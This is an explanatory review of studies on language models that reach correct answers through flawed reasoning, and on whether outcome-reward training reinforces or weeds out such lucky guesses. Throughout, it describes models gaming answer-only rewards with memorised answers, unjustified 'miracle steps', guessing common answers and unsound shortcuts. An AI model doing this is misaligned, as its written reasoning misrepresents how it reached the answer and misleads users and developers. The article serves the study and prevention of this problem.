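Unsound reasoning can reach the right answer in more ways on competition problems. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had trained with an outcome reward. They collected 680 responses, four to each of 170 problems from AIME 2024, MATH-500, AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of ways flawed reasoning could still reach the right answer. Four annotators with substantial mathematical training then checked the responses,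 sorted those with correct answers but flawed reasoning by type of flaw, and revised the list where it didn't fit.

| Kind | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | The model divides by x without checking that x is not zero. The solution happens to be x = 2. | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | The model "simplifies" 16/64 by cancelling the sixes, which gives the correct value, 1/4. | 22 |
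| Overgeneralisation from cases | The model checks that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3, then declares it true for every n. | 21 |
| Miracle steps | After several confused steps, the model writes the correct x = 1003 with no justification. | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | The model assumes that a triangle is equilateral. The largest possible area does occur in that case. | 18 |
| Errors that don't affect the outcome | The model finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value of x. | 15 |

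The counts add up to 131, but in a separate comparison of human and machine judges, Mang and colleagues list 152 flawed traces among 403 correct answers from the same model. Between 33% and 38% of its correct answers came with a flawed trace, depending on which count is right.

Some of these flaws matter much more than others. The largest group, neglected preconditions, consists mostly of missing checks that many competent students would also leave out. Numerical coincidences and miracle steps are worse, because the answer doesn't follow from the working at all. Together they make up 43 of the 131 cases and occur in about a tenth of all correct answers.

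The format of competition answers can make a wrong solution more likely to reach the correct answer by coincidence. AIME answers must be whole numbers, so a problem about a probability often asks for the sum of the numerator and the denominator. In one case the correct probability was 7/22 and the model found 9/20, both of which give 29.

### Are the unexplained answers recalled?

A miracle step leaves it unclear where the answer came from, so Mang and colleagues tested whether the model could produce answers without any reasoning. They made it write only a final answer, used a search procedure to list its 64 most probable answers, and checked whether the reference answer was among them. It was for 33% to 73% of the problems, depending on the test set. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time.

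The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed positives. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably seen some of these answers during pretraining. On this account, the model's derivation fails and it jumps to an answer it memorized.

They considered other explanations. The problems were probably not easy enough to solve without reasoning, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones on a single attempt even when it reasoned. Guessing from a small range also seems unlikely, because recall was about as high on OlympiadBench, where answers include formulas and functions. For an AIME problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 1012, 675, 1350 and 808, so the model seems to have some sense of the answer's size without reasoning.

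The evidence for memorisation is suggestive at best. The annotators labelled only 21 miracle steps, and if the comparison rests on those, the difference between 83% and 63% is about four cases. Mang and colleagues also call the link correlational. If they are right about memorisation, though, many miracle steps are remembered answers rather than lucky guesses. A model can repeat a remembered answer on every attempt, whereas a lucky guess may never recur.

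### Stronger models on selected problems

To see whether better models make the same mistakes, Mang and colleagues assembled 32 problems that the small Qwen model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but always with a flawed trace. They then collected one response to each problem from each of four leading models of 2025, and annotators checked every response by hand.

The annotators found flaws in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers (14%), 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27 (30%), 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 (42%) and 12 of o4-mini's 25 (48%). OpenAI's o4-mini tended to write very short solutions, and the annotators sometimes couldn't tell whether it had skipped a step or got it wrong, which may have raised its measured flaw rate.

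The models made different mistakes on one of these problems, which asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude found one pair by trial, tried a few others without success, and declared the first the only solution. GPT-5 ignored the case of a zero denominator while simplifying, and o4-mini made a substitution error. On another problem, about two rectangles with four corners on one line, all the models overlooked that those corners could lie in different orders.

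These percentages show that larger models still produced flawed positives as of September 2025. The spread from 14% to 48% also suggests that stronger models produce fewer of them, although the exact figures are unreliable because they rest on one response per problem. The researchers chose problems that tend to produce flawed positives, so the percentages don't estimate how often such models reason badly in general.

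### Medicine, reading and images

On a multiple-choice medical exam, the answer is a single letter, while the reasoning trace contains many claims about symptoms, mechanisms and rejected diagnoses. A model can make a false claim about a rejected diagnosis and still choose the correct letter.

In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) used distillation to train the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B to imitate reasoning traces from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Its accuracy on test questions, by majority vote over 64 samples, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. But the share of wrong steps in its reasoning also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. A third model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step, with instructions to look only for factual errors and ignore tone and confidence.

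An answer filter would not have removed the problem. On the 784 questions the model answered correctly both before and after distillation, the share of wrong steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. These are shares of steps rather than traces, so they are not directly comparable with the rates in mathematics. The underlying counts give an average of 1.8 wrong steps per correct answer before distillation and 2.3 after.

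The same data offer some support for answer labels. On questions the model got wrong both before and after distillation, 49.4% of steps were wrong before and 74.8% after, about twice the rates for correct answers. A correct answer was therefore a sign of better reasoning, though far from a guarantee that every step was true.

In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) studied questions whose reasoning a program can check, so they needed no judge. They trained two small models, with about 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, to read a text and a question about it, name the type of question, pick out the facts needed, and then answer. They checked the question type and the facts in each trace against the known solution.

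The answer was right but the trace was wrong on 25.7% of questions about overlapping events, 32.7% of questions taken from web searches, and 71.5% of questions about very short stories. Both were right on 22.6% of the story questions and only 2.5% of the web search questions. About three quarters of the right answers about stories therefore came with a wrong trace.

The strict check accounts for part of this. For the questions about overlapping events, the larger model picked the right facts 79.0% of the time after training on correct traces, but named the right type of question only 47.1% of the time. In one example, it found the correct employer's dates in the text but described the two jobs as covering equal periods, when one fell within the other. This kind of mislabelling may do little harm. The errors on the stories are harder to dismiss, because the models picked the right facts only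 24.7% of the time and still answered about 94% of the questions correctly. Their answers may not have depended on the facts they wrote down.

A model answering questions about images can also invent details. In *ContextRL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a model that correctly counted four horses in a photograph, although it had missed one on the left and invented a pink one half hidden by a fence. In one pass of reinforcement learning over 29,000 visual and mathematical questions, their system flagged 20,600 of roughly 230,000 responses (8.9%) as having correct answers but faulty reasoning. That is roughly 15% of the responses with correct answers. People checked 1,000 of the flagged responses and confirmed an error in 95.8%.

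### Why the rates differ so much

The reported rates range from 3.4% of traces to about three quarters, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an error. Two traces from Mang and colleagues' study show how broad the definition can be. In the problem, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2, and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. Every two rounds return the point to its earlier position, so the answer is also (−7, −1).

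The outcome-trained model confused stages with rounds. It undid six stages, which is only two rounds, and stopped. It still reached the correct answer because undoing any even number of rounds gives the same point. A second model, trained to satisfy a written marking scheme, worked out why two rounds cancel and drew the correct conclusion. It then added an unnecessary check and wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3). Both traces count as flawed positives, but a developer would want to discard the first and might be willing to train on the second.

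The difficulty of the problems matters at least as much. Mang and colleagues had annotators check correct answers from both of these models, and their counts give these shares of flawed traces:

| Test set | Correct answers checked | Flawed traces |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 316 | 14% |
| AIME 2024 | 71 | 41% |
| AMC 2023 | 236 | 45% |
| OlympiadBench | 236 | 53% |

With the same models and annotators, the rates were almost four times as high on the olympiad problems as on MATH-500. This is consistent with sound solutions becoming rare on hard problems while the shortcuts remain available. Developers who remove easy problems from their training data, as many do, therefore probably raise the share of flawed positives in the rest.

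The measured rate also depends on which samples the researchers examine. Uesato and colleagues examined one solution per problem, chosen from 96. For the model trained on human solutions, the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning was 11.4% when a majority vote chose the solution and 4.4% when the reward model did. Training data usually include every correct sample or a random selection of them, which is closer to what Mang and colleagues examined.

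With pass@k, each extra sample is another chance for a flawed trace to reach the correct answer. On AIME 2024, the outcome-trained Qwen model had a pass@1024 of 57.9% when only the answer had to be correct, but 26.7% when Gemini also had to accept the trace.

The measured error rate also depends on how a trace is cut into steps. Jiang and colleagues normally followed the numbering or paragraphs in the model's own text. When they instead cut 500 of the medical traces into chunks of whole sentences, the error rate before distillation was 60.1%, about twice the usual figure. Each chunk contained more claims, so it was more likely to contain a false one. Distillation still made the traces worse, raising the rate to 77.5%.

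### How reliable are the judges?

All of these rates except Bhambri and colleagues' depend on a person or a model judging whether reasoning is sound, which people find hard when the answer is correct. Uesato and colleagues' annotators gave the same verdict on 87% of traces with correct answers, but most of those traces were sound, so annotators who marked them at random at the same rates would have agreed on about 80%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34.

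On the training samples, many of which had wrong answers, the annotators agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. This figure is slightly high because the researchers had already removed annotators who often disagreed with the others. Uesato and colleagues attribute the agreement to the wrong answers, which usually come from a clear mistake, whereas a flaw that didn't affect the answer is easier to miss or dispute. They printed five randomly chosen traces that annotators had marked as flawed, and considered one of them correct, in which the annotator had objected to a blank line before the answer.

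Most large counts rely on models because they are much cheaper than people. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their annotators on 859 traces with correct answers.

| | Gemini accepted the trace | Gemini flagged the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators judged it sound | 462 | 93 |
| Annotators judged it flawed | 9 | 295 |

Gemini flagged 295 of the 304 traces that the annotators thought flawed, or 97%. But it also flagged 93 that they thought sound, which is 24% of everything it flagged. Mang and colleagues write that it makes "very few spurious accusations", but their own table doesn't support that. Overall, Gemini flagged 45% of the traces, compared with the annotators' 35%. The gap was wider on MATH-500, where Gemini flagged 30% and the annotators 14%, so more than half of Gemini's flags there were wrong. One likely reason is that it was prompted to look for "imprecise points"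 as well as errors.

This bias matters more for measuring flawed positives than for removing them. If a developer kept only the traces that Gemini accepted, the share that were sound by the annotators' standard would rise from 65% to 98%, and about one sound trace in six would be discarded. But counting Gemini's flags would overestimate how often models reason badly, especially on easier problems.

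Other judges err in the opposite direction and miss about half of the flawed responses. Lu and colleagues gave about 30,000 flawed positives to two Qwen models, with 32 billion and 235 billion parameters. Given only the question and the response, the smaller model recognised 46% as flawed and the larger recognised 51%. Adding the reference answer raised these rates only to 50% and 55%, probably because all the responses had the right answer. Given a complete reference solution, both models recognised 82%.

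However, the test favours the last condition, because Lu and colleagues built the set from responses that the smaller model had already rejected with the full solution in view, and that the larger model had also rejected. A consistent judge would have scored close to 100%, but the smaller model accepted 18% of the responses it had rejected before, so even a single judge's verdicts can change from one reading to the next.

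In medicine, the measured error rate depends heavily on which model judges the steps. Jiang and colleagues had three models judge reasoning traces from before and after distillation. In the traces from before distillation, Kimi-K2.6 marked 30.6% of steps wrong, Hunyuan-A13B 18.2% and GLM-4-32B 9.7%. The last two judged a smaller set of questions and gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. All three found more errors after distillation, as did a clinical expert who judged 150 steps without knowing which model had written them. Adjusted to the full set of steps, the expert's error rates were 27.4% before distillation, 40.7% after it and 2.4% for the teacher model. Jiang and colleagues therefore present the increase as their finding and do not claim that any one percentage is the true rate.

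Showing the judge the correct answer can also distort its verdicts. For steps that proposed or weighed a diagnosis, the error rate Kimi-K2.6 reported with the answer in view rose from 31.1% before distillation to 61.8% after it, the largest rise for any kind of step. When Jiang and colleagues hid the answer and told the judge not to penalise a step merely for considering an alternative, the rate rose from 33.2% to 43.3% on a smaller set of questions. Much of the first rise may therefore have come from the judge penalising reasonable guesses that turned out to be wrong. Across all kinds of steps, though, the rise was still large with the answer hidden, from 28.8% to 46.2%.

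## Does training reinforce lucky guesses or weed them out?

A lucky guess earns the same reward as a sound solution, so outcome rewards could teach a model to guess. But most guesses are wrong, and training discards or penalizes wrong answers. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how often unsound reasoning produces the reference answer.

### What an answer filter keeps

For a single problem, let p be the share of samples whose reasoning validly solves it, a the chance that such a sample ends with the correct answer, and b the chance that a sample with unsound reasoning does. Every kind of flawed positive counts towards b, including remembered answers and errors that cancel out.

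The value of a is below 1 because a model can reason well and still finish with a wrong answer. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls this an "Oops Moment". In one example from the team's training runs, the model derived the correct answer, 11, then started to re-examine the problem and finished with 17. The examples below assume that a is 0.95.

A share pa of all samples is sound and correct, and a share (1 − p)b is unsound and correct. An answer filter keeps both, so the sound share of the kept traces is

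s = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

| Sound share of all samples | Four-option questions (b = 0.25) | Answers that are hard to guess (b = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.2 | 49% of kept traces are sound | 96% |
| p = 0.02 | 7% | 66% |

The formula is easier to read as odds. Dividing the sound share of the kept traces by the unsound share gives

s / (1 − s) = p / (1 − p) × a / b

So the filter multiplies the odds that a sample is sound by a/b, which is 3.8 for the four-option questions and 95 for the others. On a hard four-option question, where only one sample in fifty is sound, the odds are still about 13 to 1 against a sample that passes the filter being sound.

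The rejected traces are much cleaner. With p = 0.2 and b = 0.25, only 1.6% of them are sound, because sound reasoning seldom ends in a wrong answer. Nearly all the noise in a set of preference pairs is therefore on the chosen side. If a developer pairs correct and wrong samples at random, about 48% of the pairs prefer a sound trace to an unsound one, and about 50% prefer one unsound trace to another. Fewer than 1% prefer an unsound trace to a sound one. (An unsound trace can still contain good steps, as sample C did in the cookie problem.)

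This changes as the model improves. At p = 0.8, with the same a and b, 94% of the kept traces are sound, but so are 21% of the rejected ones.

Repeating the filter should help. Suppose that fine-tuning makes the model reproduce the kept traces exactly, so that s becomes the next round's p, and that a and b stay fixed. On four-option questions with p = 0.02, the sound share then rises from 2% to 7%, 23%, 53% and 81% over four rounds. Under these assumptions, a model can learn sound reasoning even though 93% of its first batch of training traces are unsound. This result depends heavily on b staying fixed.

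### Why sound reasoning gains on average

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for GRPO. If a is greater than b, sound traces have a positive average advantage and unsound traces have a negative one.

The proof is short. A sound trace earns an average reward of a, and an unsound one earns b. The mean reward over all samples is

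μ = pa + (1 − p)b

In a large group, the mean and standard deviation in GRPO's advantage formula come close to μ and σ, where σ = √(μ(1 − μ)) because every reward is 1 or 0. The average advantage of a sound trace is therefore (a − μ)/σ, and that of an unsound trace is (b − μ)/σ. Substituting for μ gives

average advantage of sound traces = (1 − p)(a − b) / σ

average advantage of unsound traces = −p(a − b) / σ

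Since σ is positive, the signs depend only on whether a exceeds b. With p = 0.2, a = 0.95 and b = 0.25, μ is 0.39 and σ is about 0.49. Sound traces average +1.15 and unsound traces −0.29.

In this example, GRPO gives every correct response +1.25, whether or not its reasoning is sound, and every wrong response −0.80. The theorem therefore does not imply that GRPO penalises lucky guesses. Responses with unsound reasoning average below zero because three quarters of them are wrong. This makes lucky guesses rarer only if making those wrong responses less likely also makes the lucky ones less likely. That is plausible when the same habit produces both, such as skipping the derivation and picking an option.

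The effect is also weak when sound reasoning is rare. At p = 0.02, the average advantage of an unsound trace is only −0.03. About 85% of groups of eight contain no sound trace, so in those groups GRPO can only compare guesses with each other. Wen and colleagues assume a large group. The signs of the average advantages also hold for small groups, but a single update can easily point the wrong way.

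Their last step, from a positive average advantage to a steadily rising p, is less rigorous than the rest. They assume that sound traces all become more likely together, but GRPO adjusts individual responses. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites work which found that GRPO tends to reinforce responses that are already probable. A shortcut that the model writes in almost the same words each time could therefore be reinforced more than sound reasoning spread over many different solutions.

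### When unsound reasoning works better

If b exceeds a, both signs flip and GRPO trains the model away from sound reasoning. Suppose a model has memorized a problem's answer and states it correctly after 70% of its bad derivations, while its sound derivations exceed the length limit half the time. With p = 0.2, a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, the average advantage is −0.34 for sound traces and +0.08 for unsound ones. The condition a > b applies to each problem separately, so it can fail on some problems even if it holds for the dataset as a whole.

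Wen and colleagues accept that training can reinforce lucky guesses, because a model may keep biases and false beliefs from pretraining that still lead to correct answers. They suspect that traces with such flawed reasoning explain why an early version of DeepSeek-R1, trained without human examples, wrote unreadable reasoning and mixed languages. This conjecture is weak, because a trace can switch between English and Chinese without any invalid step.

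The theorem covers only training problems, and Wen and colleagues say that it guarantees nothing about new ones. It also requires groups with both correct and incorrect answers, so GRPO can't remove reasoning flaws that remain once every sample for a problem has a correct answer.

### Can the untrained model already solve these problems?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that complicates any evidence that training improves reasoning. The paper compares base models, which have had only pretraining, with the same models after RLVR. For mathematics, it used LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and MATH with only a correctness reward.

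The trained models scored higher on a single attempt, but as the number of attempts k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models overtook them on pass@k. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Two other trained models, chosen for their strong AIME results, began nearly 30 points ahead and still lost their lead. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

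At large k, however, guessing can raise pass@k substantially. A program that picked AIME answers at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64%. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a base model that reasons badly in many different ways gets many chances to produce the correct answer by luck.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read traces by hand. On GSM8K, they took the hardest problems each model could solve, where its accuracy was above zero but below 5%. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of them, and the trained model for 23. On AIME 2024, the base model had a sound trace for five of six such problems, after the researchers set aside one ambiguous case, and the trained model for four of six. In these checks, then, the base model reached the answer by sound reasoning at least once on most of the problems, although six AIME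 problems are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Wen and colleagues made the same correction to the measure itself. Their CoT-Pass@K counts a sample only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. For G samples of a problem, of which C have correct answers and D also have sound traces, the two measures are

Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K samples from the G − C without a correct answer) / (ways to choose K from all G)

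CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (ways to choose K samples from the G − D without a correct answer and a sound trace) / (ways to choose K from all G)

If 4 of 64 samples have the right answer and only one of those is sound, Pass@16 is 69% and CoT-Pass@16 is 25%.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University had trained from it on 17,000 mathematics problems using DAPO, a GRPO-style recipe. On plain pass@k, the base model caught up with the trained model, as in the earlier result. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model clearly led at every k up to 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. Its lead was larger on AIME 2025, which was published after the base model's training data ended, so the base model couldn't have remembered the answers.

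The stricter measure removes correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, as in one of the base model's traces. The problem concerns a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola and its diagonals crossing at the origin, and asks for the largest number that is always less than the square of one diagonal. The model falsely claimed that the rhombus must be a square, then placed the crossing point somewhere other than the origin, contrary to the problem statement. It still arrived at the correct answer, 480.

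The gains were less general than the paper's title suggests. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the difference was small because the base model could solve most problems soundly with enough attempts. On Minerva, training brought no improvement, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its physics questions and free-form answers. They also tested a small model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, further RLVR gave it no clear advantage at large k, even on CoT-Pass@K. In the 2025 version of the paper, Wen, Liu and colleagues claimed improvement at all values of k, but they are more careful in the final version.

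The results also depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that checked each trace three times. Wen and colleagues reported results for traces that passed all three checks, at least two, or at least one. Repeated checks reduce random mistakes but not a consistent bias. The judge was instructed to count missing steps and incomplete justification as errors, so a base model's short, sketchy solution could fail while a trained model's longer write-up of the same idea passed. The researchers did read disputed cases by hand and agreed with the judge on the critical errors.

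Lucky guesses matter much less in programming, because a program must pass a set of tests. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook trained ones on code as well, which is their strongest reply to the guessing objection. But Wen and colleagues tested two other trained models on LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems, and both kept their lead over the starting model, in one case up to 1,024 attempts. The difference came from the medium and hard problems. Differences in training method probably explain some of the disagreement.

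The dispute continued into 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argued that training on a planned sequence of problems can take a model beyond what its base model can do. Tu and colleagues reviewed both sides and found that the choice of measure and the number of samples can reverse the conclusion. They recommended treating reasoning gains as provisional until someone compares the models at equal budgets.

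The two sides disagree less about lucky guesses than they seem to. The theorem predicts that training makes existing sound solutions more frequent, and Yue and colleagues agree that it does. The theorem can't show that a model learns anything new. If p is zero on a problem, GRPO has no sound trace to reinforce and can only reward guesses.

### Does the training data get better?

Wen and colleagues also ran the DAPO recipe themselves and tracked, for each problem, the share of answers that were correct and the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning. Both shares rose from the start of training, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 training steps, with 16 model updates per step.

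They then checked the improvement without relying on the judge's verdicts, by fine-tuning the original base model on traces from different stages of training. Traces from later stages produced better models, and traces from the finished model brought the base model to nearly the same single-attempt accuracy as DAPO-Qwen-32B. This held even for traces in which the judge had found errors. These results are good evidence that training improved the traces overall, but they can't show whether any given step is valid.

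But the improvement was incomplete. After 400 steps, the model answered most training problems correctly on almost every attempt, but the median share of those correct answers with sound reasoning was only about 0.7. Because nearly all the answers were correct, the outcome reward provided almost no further training signal on these problems.

In *FAPO*, a separate study at Soochow University and ByteDance, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar level of flaws. They first had Qwen3-32B judge correct answers to the DAPO problems from three models of different sizes, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Between 20% and 40% of these answers were flawed positives. On a set of labelled examples, Qwen3-32B identified 91% of the flawed positives, and 85% of the answers it flagged were flawed.

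They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but the flawed share of its correct answers stayed at around 30%.

This is surprising because they also found that flawed positives were common on problems a model rarely solved and much less common on problems it usually solved. The formula for s predicts this pattern, since a higher p means a smaller share of the correct answers is flawed. If training had simply turned hard problems into easy ones, that share should have fallen.

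Flawed positives still had some use, however. In a trial run, Ding and colleagues gave them the same reward as wrong answers. The model ended with a higher AIME 2024 score than with the ordinary reward, but it improved more slowly at first, probably because a weak model has few fully sound solutions to learn from. With p = 0.02 and b = 0.25, a group of eight contains at least one correct answer 91% of the time, but a correct answer with sound reasoning only 14% of the time. Many flawed positives also contain mostly valid steps, so rewarding them can still teach the model something.

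Their figures for a trained 32-billion-parameter model allow a rough estimate of b. If every sound trace reaches the correct answer, b is the number of flawed positives divided by the number of unsound traces.

| Test set | Correct answers | Flawed share of correct answers | Implied b |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.9% | 15.5% | 9% |
| AIME 2025 | 29.5% | 10.9% | 4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 51.0% | 45.7% | 32% |

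On the GPQA-Diamond science questions, unsound reasoning reached the correct answer slightly more often than the 25% expected from blind guessing, which fits the idea that answer format determines much of the flaw rate. On AIME, it succeeded 40 to 90 times as often as a random number from 0 to 999 would. Most flawed positives on AIME therefore probably come from reasoning that is wrong somewhere but still leads towards the answer, not from pure luck. Ding and colleagues also checked 20 correct answers by hand on each test and found flaws in 4, 1 and 10 of them, in the table's order, which roughly matches the judge's rates.

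### Can both findings hold?

Part of the conflict arises because the percentages have different bases. The theorem concerns the share of all samples that have sound reasoning, whereas Ding and colleagues measured the share of correct samples that have flawed reasoning. Suppose training raises accuracy from 20% to 60%, and 30% of the correct answers have flawed reasoning throughout. Correct answers with sound reasoning then triple from 14% to 42% of all samples, and those with flawed reasoning also triple, from 6% to 18%. CoT-Pass@K would rise at k = 1, as Wen and colleagues found, while the flawed share of correct answers would stay where Ding and colleagues found it.

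That still needs an explanation, because the flawed share should have fallen if b had stayed fixed. In this example, if sound traces always end correctly, b must have risen from 7% to 31%, meaning that unsound reasoning led to the right answer much more often.

This is probably because unsound traces differ in how often they reach the correct answer. Suppose that, on one problem, 20% of samples reason soundly and succeed 95% of the time. Another 10% use an unsound shortcut, such as checking a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues, and also succeed 95% of the time. The remaining 70% are guesses that succeed 15% of the time. Across the unsound samples, b still averages 0.25. The results below again assume that each round of training makes the model reproduce its correct samples.

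| Rounds of training | Accuracy | Sound share of all samples | Flawed share of correct answers | Average b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 20% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 73% | 49% | 37% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 91% | 63% | 34% | 0.83 |
| 3 | 94% | 66% | 33% | 0.93 |

In every round a stays above b, so the theorem holds and the sound share keeps rising. But the wild guesses disappear first, leaving unsound traces that are nearly all shortcuts. As a result, b climbs towards a, and the reward can no longer separate sound traces from unsound ones. The flawed share settles at a third however long training continues. Wen and colleagues expected b to fall during training as models lost false beliefs and spurious associations. That may happen on some problems, but their proof doesn't require it.

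On this account, training weeds out purely lucky guesses, because they fail too often to persist, but keeps unsound reasoning that works reliably on the training problems. This is consistent with the outcome-trained Qwen model described in the previous section, in which annotators found unchecked conditions and patterns extended from a few cases more often than pure coincidence. The account remains a hypothesis, since neither team reports how the types of flaw changed during training. The teams' results also differ somewhat. Wen and colleagues saw the average share of correct answers with sound reasoning rise slowly throughout training, while Ding and colleagues saw it stay flat in a smaller model that had already had extensive mathematical training.

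Both studies trained Qwen2.5 models, which can improve even when rewards are random. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards go to sound and unsound traces equally often, so a equals b and the theorem predicts no push towards sound reasoning. Something else must have produced most of that gain, perhaps habits or remembered problems from pretraining that such training brings out whatever the rewards. A rise in accuracy on these models is therefore weak evidence that outcome rewards select sound reasoning. The AIME 2025 results are more convincing because they count only sound traces and the problems were new to the base model.

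### Removing questions that are easy to guess

Developers can't easily change how often a model reasons soundly on a problem, but they can choose problems with a low b. In the example at the start of this section, replacing four-option questions with ones that are hard to guess raised the share of kept traces with sound reasoning from 49% to 96%, without anyone having to read the traces.

Kimi Team's technical report *Kimi k1.5* (January 2025) describes an early version of this defence. The developers noticed that some hard problems have simple answers that a model can reach through wrong reasoning. They excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. For the rest, they asked a model to guess the answer without reasoning and removed the problem if the model guessed correctly within eight attempts.

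This test catches the worst cases but misses many milder ones. If a model's chance of guessing an answer is 25% per attempt, eight attempts expose the problem 90% of the time. At 5%, they expose it 34% of the time, and at 1% only 8%. Even when b is 5%, if just one sample in fifty is sound, only 28% of the traces with correct answers will be sound. The test also can't measure b directly, because the model must answer without reasoning, while many flawed positives come from reasoning that is partly right. It should still catch many remembered answers, which a model can often state without working anything out.

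Developers have since extended the practice to an open model with 501 billion parameters, whose reinforcement learning used more than 100 million responses (Reflection Team, *Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Its developers began with over a million mathematics and science questions and removed those they considered guessable. They argue that such questions teach a model to guess within its chain of thought instead of deriving the answer, and that longer reasoning then stops helping. Their account of the filter includes no measurement of this effect.

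Their definition of a guessable question covers much more than multiple choice:

- The wording may offer a short list of candidate answers.
- The quantity may have few possible values, such as the rank of a matrix, which for a 3 × 3 matrix can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.
- The answer may be unusually common across the whole set of questions, as 0, 1 and π are. A model that learned to write 1 whenever it got stuck would then earn rewards on many unrelated problems.
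- The model may be able to recite the answer from a memorised definition or formula.
- The question may give its own answer away by accident.

Reflection Team also removed questions with missing information, since a model can sometimes answer these correctly by assuming something the question never states. It capped most answers at 200 characters, partly to stop models from hedging.

These filters restrict what a model can learn from. Reflection Team rewrote some requests for proofs and derivations as questions with a short answer. In its own example, a request to derive the moment of inertia of a uniform disk becomes a question about what it is. Many physics students could answer ½MR² from memory, so it seems the guessability filter should remove the rewritten question.

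Filtering the training problems also doesn't help with guessable questions the model is given later. The DAPO problems have whole-number answers and aren't multiple choice, yet the model Ding and colleagues trained on them still used flawed reasoning for almost half of its correct answers on GPQA-Diamond. The filters also miss some problems where bad reasoning earns the reward. The rhombus problem would probably pass them all because few models would guess 480 without working it out, but a model that wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square would still get the full reward.

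## Does a correct answer show which samples are worth training on?

Removing guessable questions makes a correct answer better evidence of sound reasoning. But developers ultimately want traces that improve the model, which are not quite the same as traces with sound reasoning. Sample C in the cookie problem has the wrong answer, but a model that imitated it would practise two valid steps along with one bad division. A trace with the right answer and no visible error could still teach a bad habit. Recent experiments have found both kinds of trace.

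### Four ways to pair the same problems

In *Decomposing the Delta*, a team at Capital One tested whether answer correctness matters in choosing preference pairs. They sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from Nemotron-4B, one of NVIDIA's open reasoning models, and used DPO to train the larger Nemotron-8B on pairs of these solutions. They trained four versions. One used the conventional pairs, which prefer a correct solution to an incorrect one. The other three preferred one correct solution to another, one incorrect solution to another, and an incorrect solution to a correct one.

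All four versions, including the one trained to prefer incorrect answers over correct ones, beat the untrained model, which averaged about 71.1% on seven mathematics tests. Training the model to prefer correct answers over incorrect ones worked best, at 73.0%, and training it to prefer some incorrect answers over others worked worst, at 71.9%. The team concluded that correctness contributes to what the model learns but doesn't dominate it.

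The gain from the upside-down pairs is surprising because swapping the chosen and rejected responses exactly reverses the direction in which a pair pushes the model at the start of DPO, when both log-ratios are zero. If a small step in one direction raises accuracy, a small step in the other should lower it. Both directions seemed to help, so at least some of the gain probably has nothing to do with which response was correct. Part of it could be chance, since the paper reports no repeated runs. The team also kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which would favour every trained version over the untrained model if they chose it using the same tests.

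The experiment suggests that the correctness label made little difference to this model. But Nemotron-8B already scored above 90% on MATH-500, so there was little room for any kind of pair to improve its score. Pang and colleagues gained far more from correct-over-incorrect pairs with a weaker model. The result is too small to justify training on incorrect-over-correct pairs, and correct-over-incorrect pairs still gave the best score.

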